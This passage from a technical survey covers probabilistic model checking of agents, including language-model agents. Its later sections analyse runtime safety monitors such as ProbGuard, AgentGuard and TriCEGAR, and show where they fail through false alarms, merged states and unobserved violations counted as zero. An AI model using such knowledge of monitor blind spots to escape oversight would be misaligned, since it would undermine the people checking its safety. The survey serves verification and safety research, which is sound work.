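| all three situations | 0.7125 to 0.99 | undecided | undecided |
| parts in stock and first supplier | 0.942 to 0.99 | met | undecided |
| none | a single value for each | decided | decided |

If the range contains the threshold, the modeller has to split the merged states and check again. In the worst case, repeated splitting restores the full model. If the model leaves some of the agent's choices open, the analysis must keep those choices separate from the uncertainty about which detailed state the system is in. A stochastic game can do this by assigning the two to different players.

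Brorholt and colleagues' work on shields shows how an abstraction can be too coarse in a system with several agents. The full state of a line of ten cars consists of ten speeds and nine distances, but each car observes only three of these 19 numbers. With only that information, a middle car can never rule out a crash from behind, so the abstract model contains no safe strategy, although the full system has one. The researchers solved this by adding an assumption about the car behind, without giving the middle car more information.

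Some abstractions give no bounds. In ReNo, for example, a larger step size for the companies' output makes the model smaller, but the tool returns a single probability without indicating how far it is from the result for a smaller step size.

### Sampling runs instead of building the states

Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds. The simulator needs to store only the current state, so memory use does not grow with the number of states. This makes the method suitable for agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals and often have state spaces that are too large for exhaustive checking, or even infinite (*Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, 2026).

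Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. Let p be the true probability, p̂ the share of k independent runs that satisfy the property, and ε the largest acceptable error. The inequality bounds the probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²). If this may be no larger than δ, then

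2e^(−2kε²) ≤ δ, and therefore k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of ε = 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) requires ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The formula does not include the number of states, so a model with 10²⁰ states needs as many runs as one with ten. Model size affects only how long each run takes.

Making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. Suppose a customer requires a delivery probability of 0.856, and the merchant who always hires courier B delivers with probability 0.8571. By the formula, being 95 per cent sure of reaching the right verdict takes about 5.6 million runs, whereas interval iteration settled the same question in six rounds.

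Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, a more efficient method that needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01. They found that many tools use approximations that are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. Of ten tools that could choose the number of runs for a given error, only two used a method with a proven guarantee, and PRISM was not one of them. The earlier estimate of about 7,000 runs for ReNo's production target also relies on such an approximation.

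#### Rare violations

Suppose an agent breaks a serious commitment in one run out of 100,000. A sample of 18,445 runs has a 0.83 probability of containing no violations. If it contains none, we can conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of a violation is below about 0.00016, which is 16 times the true value. Estimating the true value to within 10 per cent would require about 400 violations, and therefore about 40 million simulated runs.

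Commitments to compensate have a milder form of the same problem. If the manufacturer violates c-2 in one run out of ten, only those runs show whether it pays compensation, so checking the commitment takes about ten times as many runs.

Rare events can distort estimates of expected cost even more. Budde and colleagues tested a standard method on a model whose expected cost depends entirely on one rare, very expensive outcome. With samples of 500 runs, the method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 39 per cent of the time, because most samples missed the expensive outcome.

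#### Open choices and endless runs

A simulator must pick an action wherever the model leaves a choice open. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues chose uniformly at random among the available actions, which turned the MDPs into Markov chains. For the merchant with two couriers, this gives 0.882 instead of the minimum of 0.857, so sampling alone does not establish compliance in the sense of ProMoca.

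A simulation also has to stop at some point, so deadlines are easy to check but requirements that apply forever are hard. No finite run can show that payments never stop, unless the simulator detects that the system has entered a part of the model it will never leave. Nested formulas are also difficult because the tool would need a new sample from every state where it evaluates the inner probability.

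#### An experiment with a language-model agent

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied statistical model checking to a population that included one agent controlled by a language model. It used Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups live on a grid and unhappy agents move to a random empty cell. In this experiment, an agent was happy if at least 70 per cent of its neighbours belonged to its own group. The grid had 400 cells, about 80 per cent of them occupied.

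Ordinary agents compared group labels. The special agent received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and a locally run language model classified each neighbour as similar or not. In both versions, the share of happy agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 within 60 steps, and statistical tests found no difference between the versions.

Each version needed only 20 runs. The original took about 2 seconds, and the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds (almost two and a half hours) because each of its 1,220 calls to the language model lasted about 7.3 seconds. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take about 95 days. The time each run takes, rather than the number of states, now limits the check.

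The experiment provides little evidence about whether the language model affects the population. One agent among about 320 directly changes the share of happy agents by only 0.003, while the researchers allowed confidence intervals up to 0.1 wide. The agent could have misjudged every neighbour without a visible effect, unless its moves had unsettled many others. The small number of runs also depends on the low variation between them. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume low variation, would require 738 runs for intervals of that width. Budde and colleagues list the stopping rule of MultiVeStA, the tool used here, among those without a proven guarantee.

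### What each method keeps

A modeller can combine these methods, for example by counting identical customers and storing the resulting model in a decision diagram. The combination has the limits of each method, so the diagram cannot recover the customer identities that the counting removed.

| Method | Exactness | Kinds of property | Individual agents | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-order reduction | exact | LTL and PCTL without "next"; for costs and deadlines, only the worst case unless the conditions are stricter | kept | automatic once the tool has rules for independence |
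| Decision diagrams | exact apart from numerical error | all PCTL and LTL properties | kept | automatic, but speed is unpredictable |
| Counting identical agents | exact | properties that treat the counted agents alike | lost, except for any modelled separately | partly automatic; the agents must be identical |
| Checking agents separately | a guaranteed bound | properties that follow from the agents' separate guarantees | kept | someone usually has to find the assumptions |
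| Abstraction that merges different states | a range, which may contain the threshold | properties whose labels survive the merging | depends on what is merged | someone or some program has to choose what to merge |
| Statistical model checking | an estimate with a stated error and confidence | mainly properties with a deadline, in models without open choices | kept | automatic |

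## Checking agent programs and trained policies directly

In ProMoca and ReNo, the modeller describes how the agent behaves, so the results hold for the real agent only if this description is accurate. The agent's program may contain a bug that the modeller did not copy into the model, and nobody can write out by hand how a neural network will react to thousands of situations. If the agent is software, a tool can run it in each situation and record what it does. The modeller then has to specify only which actions are possible in the environment and how likely each outcome is.

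### Programs written as beliefs and goals

Several programming languages describe agents in terms of beliefs and goals. A program lists what the agent believes, what it wants to achieve and which rules it uses to choose actions, and an interpreter applies the rules repeatedly. Such programs suit model checking because the agent's current beliefs and goals already form a state.

GOAL is one of these languages. Yang and Holvoet, in *Making Model Checking Feasible for GOAL*, explain how to translate its programs with a puzzle about seven blocks on a table. At the start, block 1 is on block 2, which is on block 3, while block 4 is on 5 and block 6 is on 7. The agent wants to build different towers. It may put a block on a tower that is correct so far if the block belongs there, and it may move any misplaced block to the table. The translation works as follows:

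1. Take the initial beliefs as the first state.
2. Derive what follows from them, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear.
3. Find every action that the rules allow. At the start of the puzzle, the agent can move block 1, 4 or 6 to the table.
4. Apply the effects of each action to the beliefs. Each new set of beliefs becomes a new state, and the translation continues from there.

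This version handles only one agent with one goal. It also returns no model if the search ends outside the goal state, so it cannot show how often a faulty program gets stuck. The later journal version, *Making model checking feasible for GOAL* (2024), translates GOAL programs into PRISM models.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) extends the approach to several agents and to actions that can fail. In their example, three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station in a warehouse. To avoid collisions, each robot needs permission from a fourth agent before it enters a location. Some failures, such as a docking error, are harmless, but another kind of movement error crashes the system.

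The translation produces a Markov chain for Storm. It multiplies the probabilities of the robots' actions and rescales the products so that the transition probabilities from each state add up to 1. If the program allows three actions and specifies no probabilities for them, each gets probability 1/3. Storm's answer is then calculated for a random choice among the actions, not for the worst choice, as with PRISM's `dtmc` keyword.

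The number of states depends strongly on how many deliveries each robot has to make:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Building the model (seconds) | Checking in Storm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 89 | 7 |
| 2 | 22,572 | 6,363 | 348 |
| 3 | 45,743 | 25,008 | 2,153 |

From the first row to the last, the number of states grows 25-fold, but the time to build the model grows 280-fold, to almost seven hours. The number of states also depends on the mix of deliveries. If each robot makes two deliveries from the same station, the model has only 8,484 states.

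The experiment checked whether the robots have some chance of finishing without errors and whether they stay safe with probability 1. Checking these properties does not require transition probabilities, because both depend only on which transitions are possible. NuSMV, a model checker without probabilities, gave the same answers and was somewhat faster. The experiment shows that the translation works for three robots, but it does not measure how reliably they deliver.

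To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet also check each robot alone and then all three robots with one delivery each. For the largest example, checking these 11 small models takes 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full system. Any error found in a small model is a real error in the program, but finding no errors doesn't prove that the full system has none. For example, a conflict might arise only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first. A follow-up, *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL* (2025), reports faster checking, again with up to three robots.

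### Running the program inside a model checker

An earlier method executes the agent's code instead of translating its rules. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs a Java interpreter for the agent's language along every possible path and checks formulas about the agent's beliefs, goals and actions. The result applies directly to the code the developer will use.

This is slow because each step of the agent involves many Java instructions. Yang and Holvoet cite a case in which AJPF took 9 hours to verify a property of a program controlling two robots that collect rubbish on a small grid. Another model checker, SPIN, verified the same property in 65 seconds on a translated version of the program. AJPF visited far fewer states than SPIN (23,655 compared with 333,413), so its slowness came from executing each step.

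In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore use AJPF only to build the model, which they export to SPIN or PRISM for checking. This saves time when a developer checks several properties with the same exported model, but not when checking only one. In a test with an agent that coordinates four satellites, AJPF alone took 11 to 22 minutes for each of five formulas, and AJPF with SPIN took about as long. Building one model with all the labels took 22 minutes, and SPIN then needed about a minute in total to check the five formulas and a sixth on which AJPF had crashed.

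PRISM also needs probabilities, which come from the environment. The modeller writes the environment in Java and lists the possible outcomes of each random event with their probabilities. When the program runs normally, it picks one outcome at random, but AJPF's search tries them all and labels each branch with its probability.

The main example is an unmanned aircraft that has to avoid other aircraft, with a sensor that detects only 90 per cent of impending collisions. Slightly shortened, one command of the exported model is:

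```
[] state=3 -> 0.9:(state'=4) & (collision'=true)
            + 0.1:(state'=11) & (collision'=true);
```

A collision is impending in both cases, but the agent learns of it only in state 4. PRISM computes a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft evades every impending collision. AJPF cannot compute this probability, but it verified that the agent always evades if it believes a collision is coming. Together, these results show that the agent's rules are sound and that all the risk comes from the sensor.

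The figure of 0.9 applies to a flight with one encounter. Since the formula covers the whole flight, ten independent encounters would reduce the probability to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The largest model has only 408 states; AJPF took 19 seconds to build it and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check it. The export always produces a Markov chain, so the model cannot leave the order in which two agents act unspecified.

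### Querying a trained policy

Many agents have no readable rules to translate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts a neural network until the network selects actions that earn high rewards. The trained network serves as the agent's strategy, or policy. A tool called COOL-MC can check such a policy without analysing the network's internal workings:

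1. Start with the initial state of an environment written in the PRISM language.
2. Give the state to the policy and record the action it returns.
3. Add the possible results of that action, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no more appear.
5. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

Suppose a network has learned to choose between the merchant's two couriers, and the environment also counts how often a parcel has come back. The full MDP has a separate state for each count. If the network picks courier A for a new parcel, the tool adds only the states "delivered" and "lost". Courier A never brings a parcel back, so the tool never builds the other states or queries the network about them.

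The state-space reductions in the previous section mostly keep all the agent's options. This method removes every option the policy does not take, so Storm returns the probability for this policy alone. If the developer trains the network further, someone has to build and check the chain again.

### Several trained agents in turn-based games

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, applies this loop to games in which agents take turns. Each agent has its own network. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and the tool sends the state to that agent's network. These are some of the results:

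| Game | Event | Probability | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, 5 hit points each | agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 |
| Pokémon battle, 20 hit points, one healing potion | agent 1 uses its potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 |
| collecting coins on a 4 × 4 grid, 3 agents | agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 |
| choosing between two gambles, 25 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| choosing between two gambles, 100 agents | agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 |

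For the second battle, the full model has more than 31 million states and 516 million transitions, and the computer ran out of memory. The policies reach only 6,720 states. For a complete battle that starts with 100 hit points, the computer again ran out of memory on the full model, and the policy-based method had not finished after 24 hours.

In the gambling game, full model checking handled 23 agents, with about 101 million states, but failed at 24. Gross's method handled 100 agents, but the model had only 100 states and 100 transitions. Every state needs at least one transition, so each has exactly one, and nothing in the model is random. All the agents apparently choose the safe gamble and pass the turn on. A single run of the game would have given the same information. The test shows that policies with predictable results can keep a model tiny, but not that the method can handle 100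 agents whose actions have uncertain results.

The two methods also computed different probabilities. Full model checking computed the highest probability of losing under any behaviour of the agents, whereas the policy-based method computed the probability under one particular set of networks. If one of the 100 agents changes its policy, the policy-based result no longer applies. A developer who controls only one agent could query that agent's network and leave the others' choices open. The result would be an MDP, which would provide a worst-case guarantee but be a larger model.

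One of the queries shows that a trained policy can also pass because of a badly written formula. In noughts and crosses, Gross reports that agent 2 always marks three particular cells in a fixed order. With `a`, `b` and `c` for agent 2's marks in these cells, the formula has this form:

```
((("a_empty" U "a") U "b") U "c")
```

It has probability 1, but it is also true if the agent marks `c` first, then `a`, then `b`. The inner conditions only have to come true at some point, which may be after `c`. The following formula does fix the order:

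```
(!"b" U "a") & (!"c" U "b")
```

### Language models as policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, replace the trained network with a language model. This needs two more components, because a language model reads and writes text. An encoder I turns each state s into a prompt, and a parser O turns the language model's answer into an action. With f for the language model, the policy is

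π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

One of the tasks is a slippery version of the Frozen Lake grid world, with 16 cells, four holes and a frisbee as the goal. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability about 1/3, and otherwise slips to one side. The prompt gives the positions of the frisbee and the holes, the effect of each move, the chance of slipping and the agent's current position. The answer should contain only the name of one action. If the parser finds no valid action in the answer, it can use a default.

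In the second task, a taxi must not run out of fuel, and in the third, a trader must not go bankrupt. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with policies from reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of failure:

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into a hole | Trading: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
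| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. Its Markov chain has only 4 states and 10 transitions, but the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven cells. The numbers match an agent that always answers "up", which slides back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes, and never reaches the frisbee. It meets the safety requirement trivially, like a merchant who never makes an offer. A second query for the probability of reaching the frisbee would have shown this.

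The zeros for trading may have a similar cause. The chains for Gemma 3n and Mistral have exactly the same size, as one would expect if neither model ever bought anything. The study gives the probability of bankruptcy but not of reaching the target capital.

For the taxi, four of the five language models produced chains with 11 states and 11 transitions. Each of these chains has only one possible run, as in the gambling game with 100 agents, so the probability could only be 0 or 1. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and the model gave two invalid answers, so the parser's default action may have contributed to its success. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven because the trained policy learned to transport passengers, whereas the prompt for the language models mentions only the fuel station. The trained policy's chain has 252 states.

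Frozen Lake provides the clearest evidence of poor decisions, because the chains of four language models include the whole grid. All four models almost always fall into a hole, although a much better policy exists. But they are far smaller than today's leading models, and Gross and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompts, so the failure rates are weak evidence of what current models could do.

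Generating the language models' answers takes nearly all the computing time. Gemma 3n took 3 seconds for all 17 states of Frozen Lake, including one for the end of the game. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took 15,276 seconds, or about 15 minutes per state.

### The probabilities of a language model's next words

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random, and repeating this with the longer text. This process is a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build this chain and check it with Storm. They need no environment model, because the language model supplies all the probabilities.

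The full chain would be far too large, with thousands of possible tokens at each step. The tool LLMCHECKER therefore keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches a limit α or there are k of them. It represents all the remaining tokens at that step with a single end state. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting male and female words or by comparing the text with a protected work.

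The omission often costs little at a single step. In a test with 153 prompts, the three most probable tokens of the Gemma models had a total probability above 0.9 on average. Over several steps, however, the omitted part adds up. If the tool keeps a share α at each of L steps, the chain covers a share α^L of all texts. For α = 0.8 and five tokens, this is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

so up to two thirds of the probability can end up outside the model, and even more if the limit k takes effect first.

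One experiment used these settings with the prompt "The player won because". For Mistral 7B, the probability that the text leans towards male words within five tokens was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female words. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model has a male bias. Among the texts in the chain, a lean towards male words is about 12 times as likely. But both numbers are lower bounds for the full language model, and the omitted texts could reverse the order. Another query could compute the probability of reaching an end state for omitted tokens, and adding that probability to each number would give an upper bound.

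The same caution applies to a copyright test that used the opening words of Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. The probability of continuing with text very close to the original was 0.33 for Gemma 7B and 0.06 for Gemma 2B. With α = 0.9 and five tokens, the chain may omit up to 41 per cent of the probability, so the true ranges could overlap. A result of 0 can also have a trivial cause, as when Gemma 7B scored 0 for both male and female words only because it produced no useful text from the opening it was given.

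Longer texts soon become impossible to check. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the number of states multiplies with each added token. If the tool keeps three tokens at each step, there are 364 possible texts with up to five added tokens and more than five billion with up to 20. Even the five-token check of Mistral took over 13 hours on a server with far more memory than an ordinary PC. An agent's reasoning before a single action can easily run to hundreds of tokens.

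### What the guarantees rest on

The probability computed for a trained policy is only as accurate as the model of the environment. For a language model, it also depends on the encoder and the parser. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check. Experiments with LLMCHECKER suggest that small changes can matter, because replacing "player" with a near-synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" noticeably changed the probability of male words.

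The policy must also give the same answer every time. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed, so that a language model always responds to a prompt in the same way. Gross's study of turn-based games takes the most probable action in each state. In practice, agents often choose at random. Suppose that the merchant's policy picks courier A with probability 0.7 and courier B with probability 0.3. With the most probable action, A, the delivery probability is 0.9. If the policy really does choose at random each time, the probability p satisfies

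p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.3p), so p = 0.81/0.91 ≈ 0.890.

At a threshold of 0.9, the merchant passes the check but fails in use.

If the probabilities of the actions are known, the tool can put them into the chain. Otherwise someone has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate to within 0.01 requires 18,445 answers per state. The agent has to act in 11 cells of Frozen Lake, so the total is about 200,000 answers. At the speeds in the study, generating them would take Gemma 3n about ten hours and DeepSeek almost six years. The final probability would also be an estimate.

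Memory is a bigger obstacle, because all these policies see only the current state, while a language-model agent normally also sees its earlier actions and their results. The modeller can add this history to the state, but the number of prompts then grows quickly. If the agent on Frozen Lake remembered its last three positions, there would be up to 17³ = 4,913 combinations, and at 15 minutes each, DeepSeek could need 51 days to answer them all. An agent that keeps its whole history never returns to an earlier state, so the model becomes a tree like that of LLMCHECKER. For such agents, merging similar situations, perhaps in a model learned from recorded runs, is more practical than querying the agent in every state.

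## Checking models learned from the recorded behaviour of language-model agents

Nobody can write a full PRISM description of the environment of an agent that deals with web pages, e-mails or people. A developer can instead record the agent's runs and learn a Markov model from the recordings. This model describes the combined behaviour of the agent and its environment in those runs.

### From counts to a probability

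Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, explain the method with a household robot controlled by a language model. The robot is cooking when it gets a second task, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record the traces.
2. Turn each recorded situation into a symbolic state by answering a few yes-or-no questions. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Three questions give at most eight states.
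3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and divide by the total. In Wang and Wei's example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", so the estimated probability is 31/184 ≈ 0.168.
4. Label the unsafe state and let a model checker compute the probability of reaching it from every other state.

Suppose that the traces cover 64 cooking sessions, each starting with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen. Counting only changes of state, the developer finds:

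| From | To | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the kitchen | stove off, session over | 60 | 0.6 |
| in the kitchen | away | 40 | 0.4 |
| away | back in the kitchen | 36 | 0.9 |
| away | away for ten minutes (unsafe) | 4 | 0.1 |

Let k be the probability of a later violation when the robot is in the kitchen, and a the same probability when it is away. Then

k = 0.4a and a = 0.1 + 0.9k, so a = 0.1/0.64 ≈ 0.156 and k = 0.0625.

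The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.94 in the kitchen and 0.84 outside it. A monitor that intervenes when this probability falls below 0.9 would do so as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen.

The value for the start of a session, 0.0625, is 4/64, the share of sessions that ended in a violation. If all the runs start in the same state and reach a final state, a chain fitted in this way always reproduces the share of runs that ended in each final state. The chain therefore adds nothing to plain counting for estimating how often a whole run goes wrong, but it is useful in the middle of a run because it gives a separate estimate for each state.

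### ProbGuard in a simulated household

ProbGuard uses such estimates to monitor an agent while it works. A domain expert supplies the yes-or-no questions, the definition of "unsafe" and a list of impossible transitions, which took about 200 lines of Python for the household. PRISM computes the probability of remaining safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when this falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The monitor can halt the agent or re-prompt the language model with an added warning that identifies the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

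Wang and Wei tested both on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They recorded 30 traces for each task. The last column below, a comparison the paper does not make, shows what the completion rate would be if tasks were refused at random until the same share of runs was unsafe.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed with random refusals |
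|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the baseline's completed tasks. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but kept less than a fifth of the completed tasks.

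The monitor did better than random refusal at every setting, so the learned probabilities carry information about risk. With halting, the advantage was modest. At θ = 0.9, unsafe runs fell by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49, so the monitor stopped more runs that would have completed the task than runs that would have become unsafe. Re-prompting was clearly better, but about 38 per cent of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. Fewer tasks were completed than without the monitor, so on balance the runs that were kept from becoming unsafe did not go on to complete their tasks.

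The monitor adds little delay. Because the chain stays fixed, the tool can compute all the probabilities in advance and look them up in less than 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states. The bigger practical drawback is that each task has its own chain, so a developer has to let the agent attempt a new task many times without protection before the monitor can help.

### ProbGuard in a driving simulator

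The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, so the test shows that the method works with other kinds of agent but provides no evidence about how well it works with language models. The symbolic states record details such as the car's speed, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the car in front. Some rules have deadlines, for example that the car must stop within ten seconds when it approaches a yellow light. To check these rules, the tool combines the chain with a small automaton that counts down the remaining steps.

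Wang and Wei measured how many seconds before a violation the first warning came, in seven scenarios that lead to violations. They compared the results with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule:

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| stop at a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
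| stop at a red light (second) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| stop at a red light (third) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| avoid collisions (first scenario) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| avoid collisions (second) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *false alarms on safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave warnings of up to 15.84 seconds. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning was less than a second, and in one of those it was 0.01 seconds, shorter than the 0.1 seconds or so the monitor needs for each check. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

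The high rate of false alarms probably stems from the training data. If a chain learns mainly from scenarios chosen because they lead to violations, it assigns a high risk even to ordinary states. In a difficult left turn, for instance, the chain gave a slow car a 47 per cent risk of collision even though no priority vehicle or pedestrian was ahead. With a threshold of 0.7 on the probability of safety, that state triggers an alarm.

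The comparison with REDriver is also closer than the headline result suggests. At the threshold where it raised no false alarms, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. It is hard to say which monitor is better without knowing REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting.

### Updating the model while the agent runs

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and then leaves it unchanged. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model while the agent runs. The developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a function call that logs each transition. A background process updates the transition counts of an MDP, converts it into the PRISM language and repeatedly checks it with Storm. If a probability crosses a threshold, the system can alert a person or stop the agent.

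Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The demonstration shows that AgentGuard's parts work together, but Koohestani reports no measurements of whether the alerts are correct or prevent failures. ProbGuard, by contrast, has experimental results.

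Modelling the agent as an MDP also affects what the results mean. In Koohestani's illustration, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code in 75 per cent of cases and searches for similar function calls in the other 25 per cent. If the first search leads to a fix with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.8, the agent succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. AgentGuard would report 0.8, because it computes `Pmax`, which assumes the best choice every time. This is an upper limit that the agent may never come near, although Koohestani describes it as a prediction of how likely a fix is. To predict what the agent will do, the tool would have to include the observed frequencies of the agent's choices, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

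### Learning the states from the traces

Both tools need a person to define the states. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) try to automate this step. Their program records the agent's variables at each tool call, such as the number of files written, and builds a tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables. Each path through the tree ends in one symbolic state.

The program picks the question that most reduces uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which tool the agent will use next. If half of the recorded situations precede a "read" and half a "write", the entropy is 1 bit. If the question "has the agent written any files?" separates the two groups perfectly, it reduces the entropy to 0, a gain of 1 bit. The program stops splitting when no question reduces the entropy enough.

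A state that predicts the next tool well can still predict violations poorly. An agent may run the same test command after a careful change and after a reckless one, so predicting the next tool doesn't require the tree to separate the two. The paper's appendix mentions grouping situations by whether a violation follows, but the prototype groups them by the next tool.

The design also includes automatic refinement. When the model checker finds a violation that no recorded trace supports, the program should split the state responsible and check again. Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented this loop, so TriCEGAR currently learns its states from the traces but does not refine them after a failed check.

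The researchers tested only whether the tool could detect unusual behaviour, not whether it could predict violations. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces of file operations and 1,000 with anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The tool multiplies the probabilities of a trace's transitions and flags the trace if the product is unusually low. It detected both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms about the balance of reading and writing, which the researchers attribute to states that are too general. They report no detection or false-alarm rates.

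TriCEGAR computes the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure, and the paper suggests using such bounds as "conservative risk indicators". Both are best-case values, so a cautious user would instead need the minimum probability of success and the maximum probability of failure.

### When one state hides two histories

A Markov chain is accurate only if the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This is easy to arrange for a game, but *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) points out that a language-model agent's environment returns text, such as web pages and terminal output, with no fixed set of states. Someone has to decide which parts of the history matter, and the answer depends on the goal.

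The stove example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 20 of the robot's 40 absences were to fetch a package, and that it always came back in time. In the other 20 it helped carry groceries, and four of those ended in a violation. The chain has only one state for "away", with a risk of 0.1 per absence. Assuming that the robot faces the average risk once it is back in the kitchen, the probabilities of staying safe are:

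| Errand | True probability | Estimate from the merged state |
|---|---|---|
| package | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| groceries | 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75 | 0.84 |

The monitor interrupts every harmless trip to the porch if the threshold is 0.9, and ignores the groceries if it is 0.8. Merging doesn't change the estimate for a whole session, which is still 0.0625 because it equals the share of sessions that went wrong. But it makes the estimates in the middle of a run less accurate, and a monitor relies on those.

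*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by using an algorithm to infer hidden states. The algorithm starts with a tree that keeps all histories separate and merges two points only if what follows them looks similar. With enough traces, it would keep the two errands separate, but *ATLAS* learned each model from just 20. Even if both errands were equally risky, all four violations would fall on the same errand about one time in ten, so 40 runs of one errand without a violation are hardly enough to tell the two apart.

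A developer can also test the fitted chain against the recordings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this for chains fitted to traces from seven agent frameworks by comparing how long the chain and the real agent take to succeed. A statistical test showed no significant difference for any of the seven. This is useful evidence about the length of whole runs, but a chain can pass such a test and still give the wrong risk for a particular state.

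### Rare transitions and long runs

If a transition appears in no trace, plain counting gives it probability 0. Koohestani and colleagues accept this in TriCEGAR because they want the model to contain only observed behaviour. It is dangerous when predicting violations, because an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of 20 has a probability of 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 of never breaking it in 30 traces. Checking the resulting model would then give a violation probability of 0.

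For household tasks, Wang and Wei add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has two possible next states and the robot has never moved to the unsafe one in ten visits, the estimated probability of that move is 1/12 ≈ 0.083 instead of 0. After 1,000 visits it would be 1/1,002. This avoids treating an unobserved transition as impossible, but with few visits the estimate depends more on the added 1 than on the agent's behaviour.

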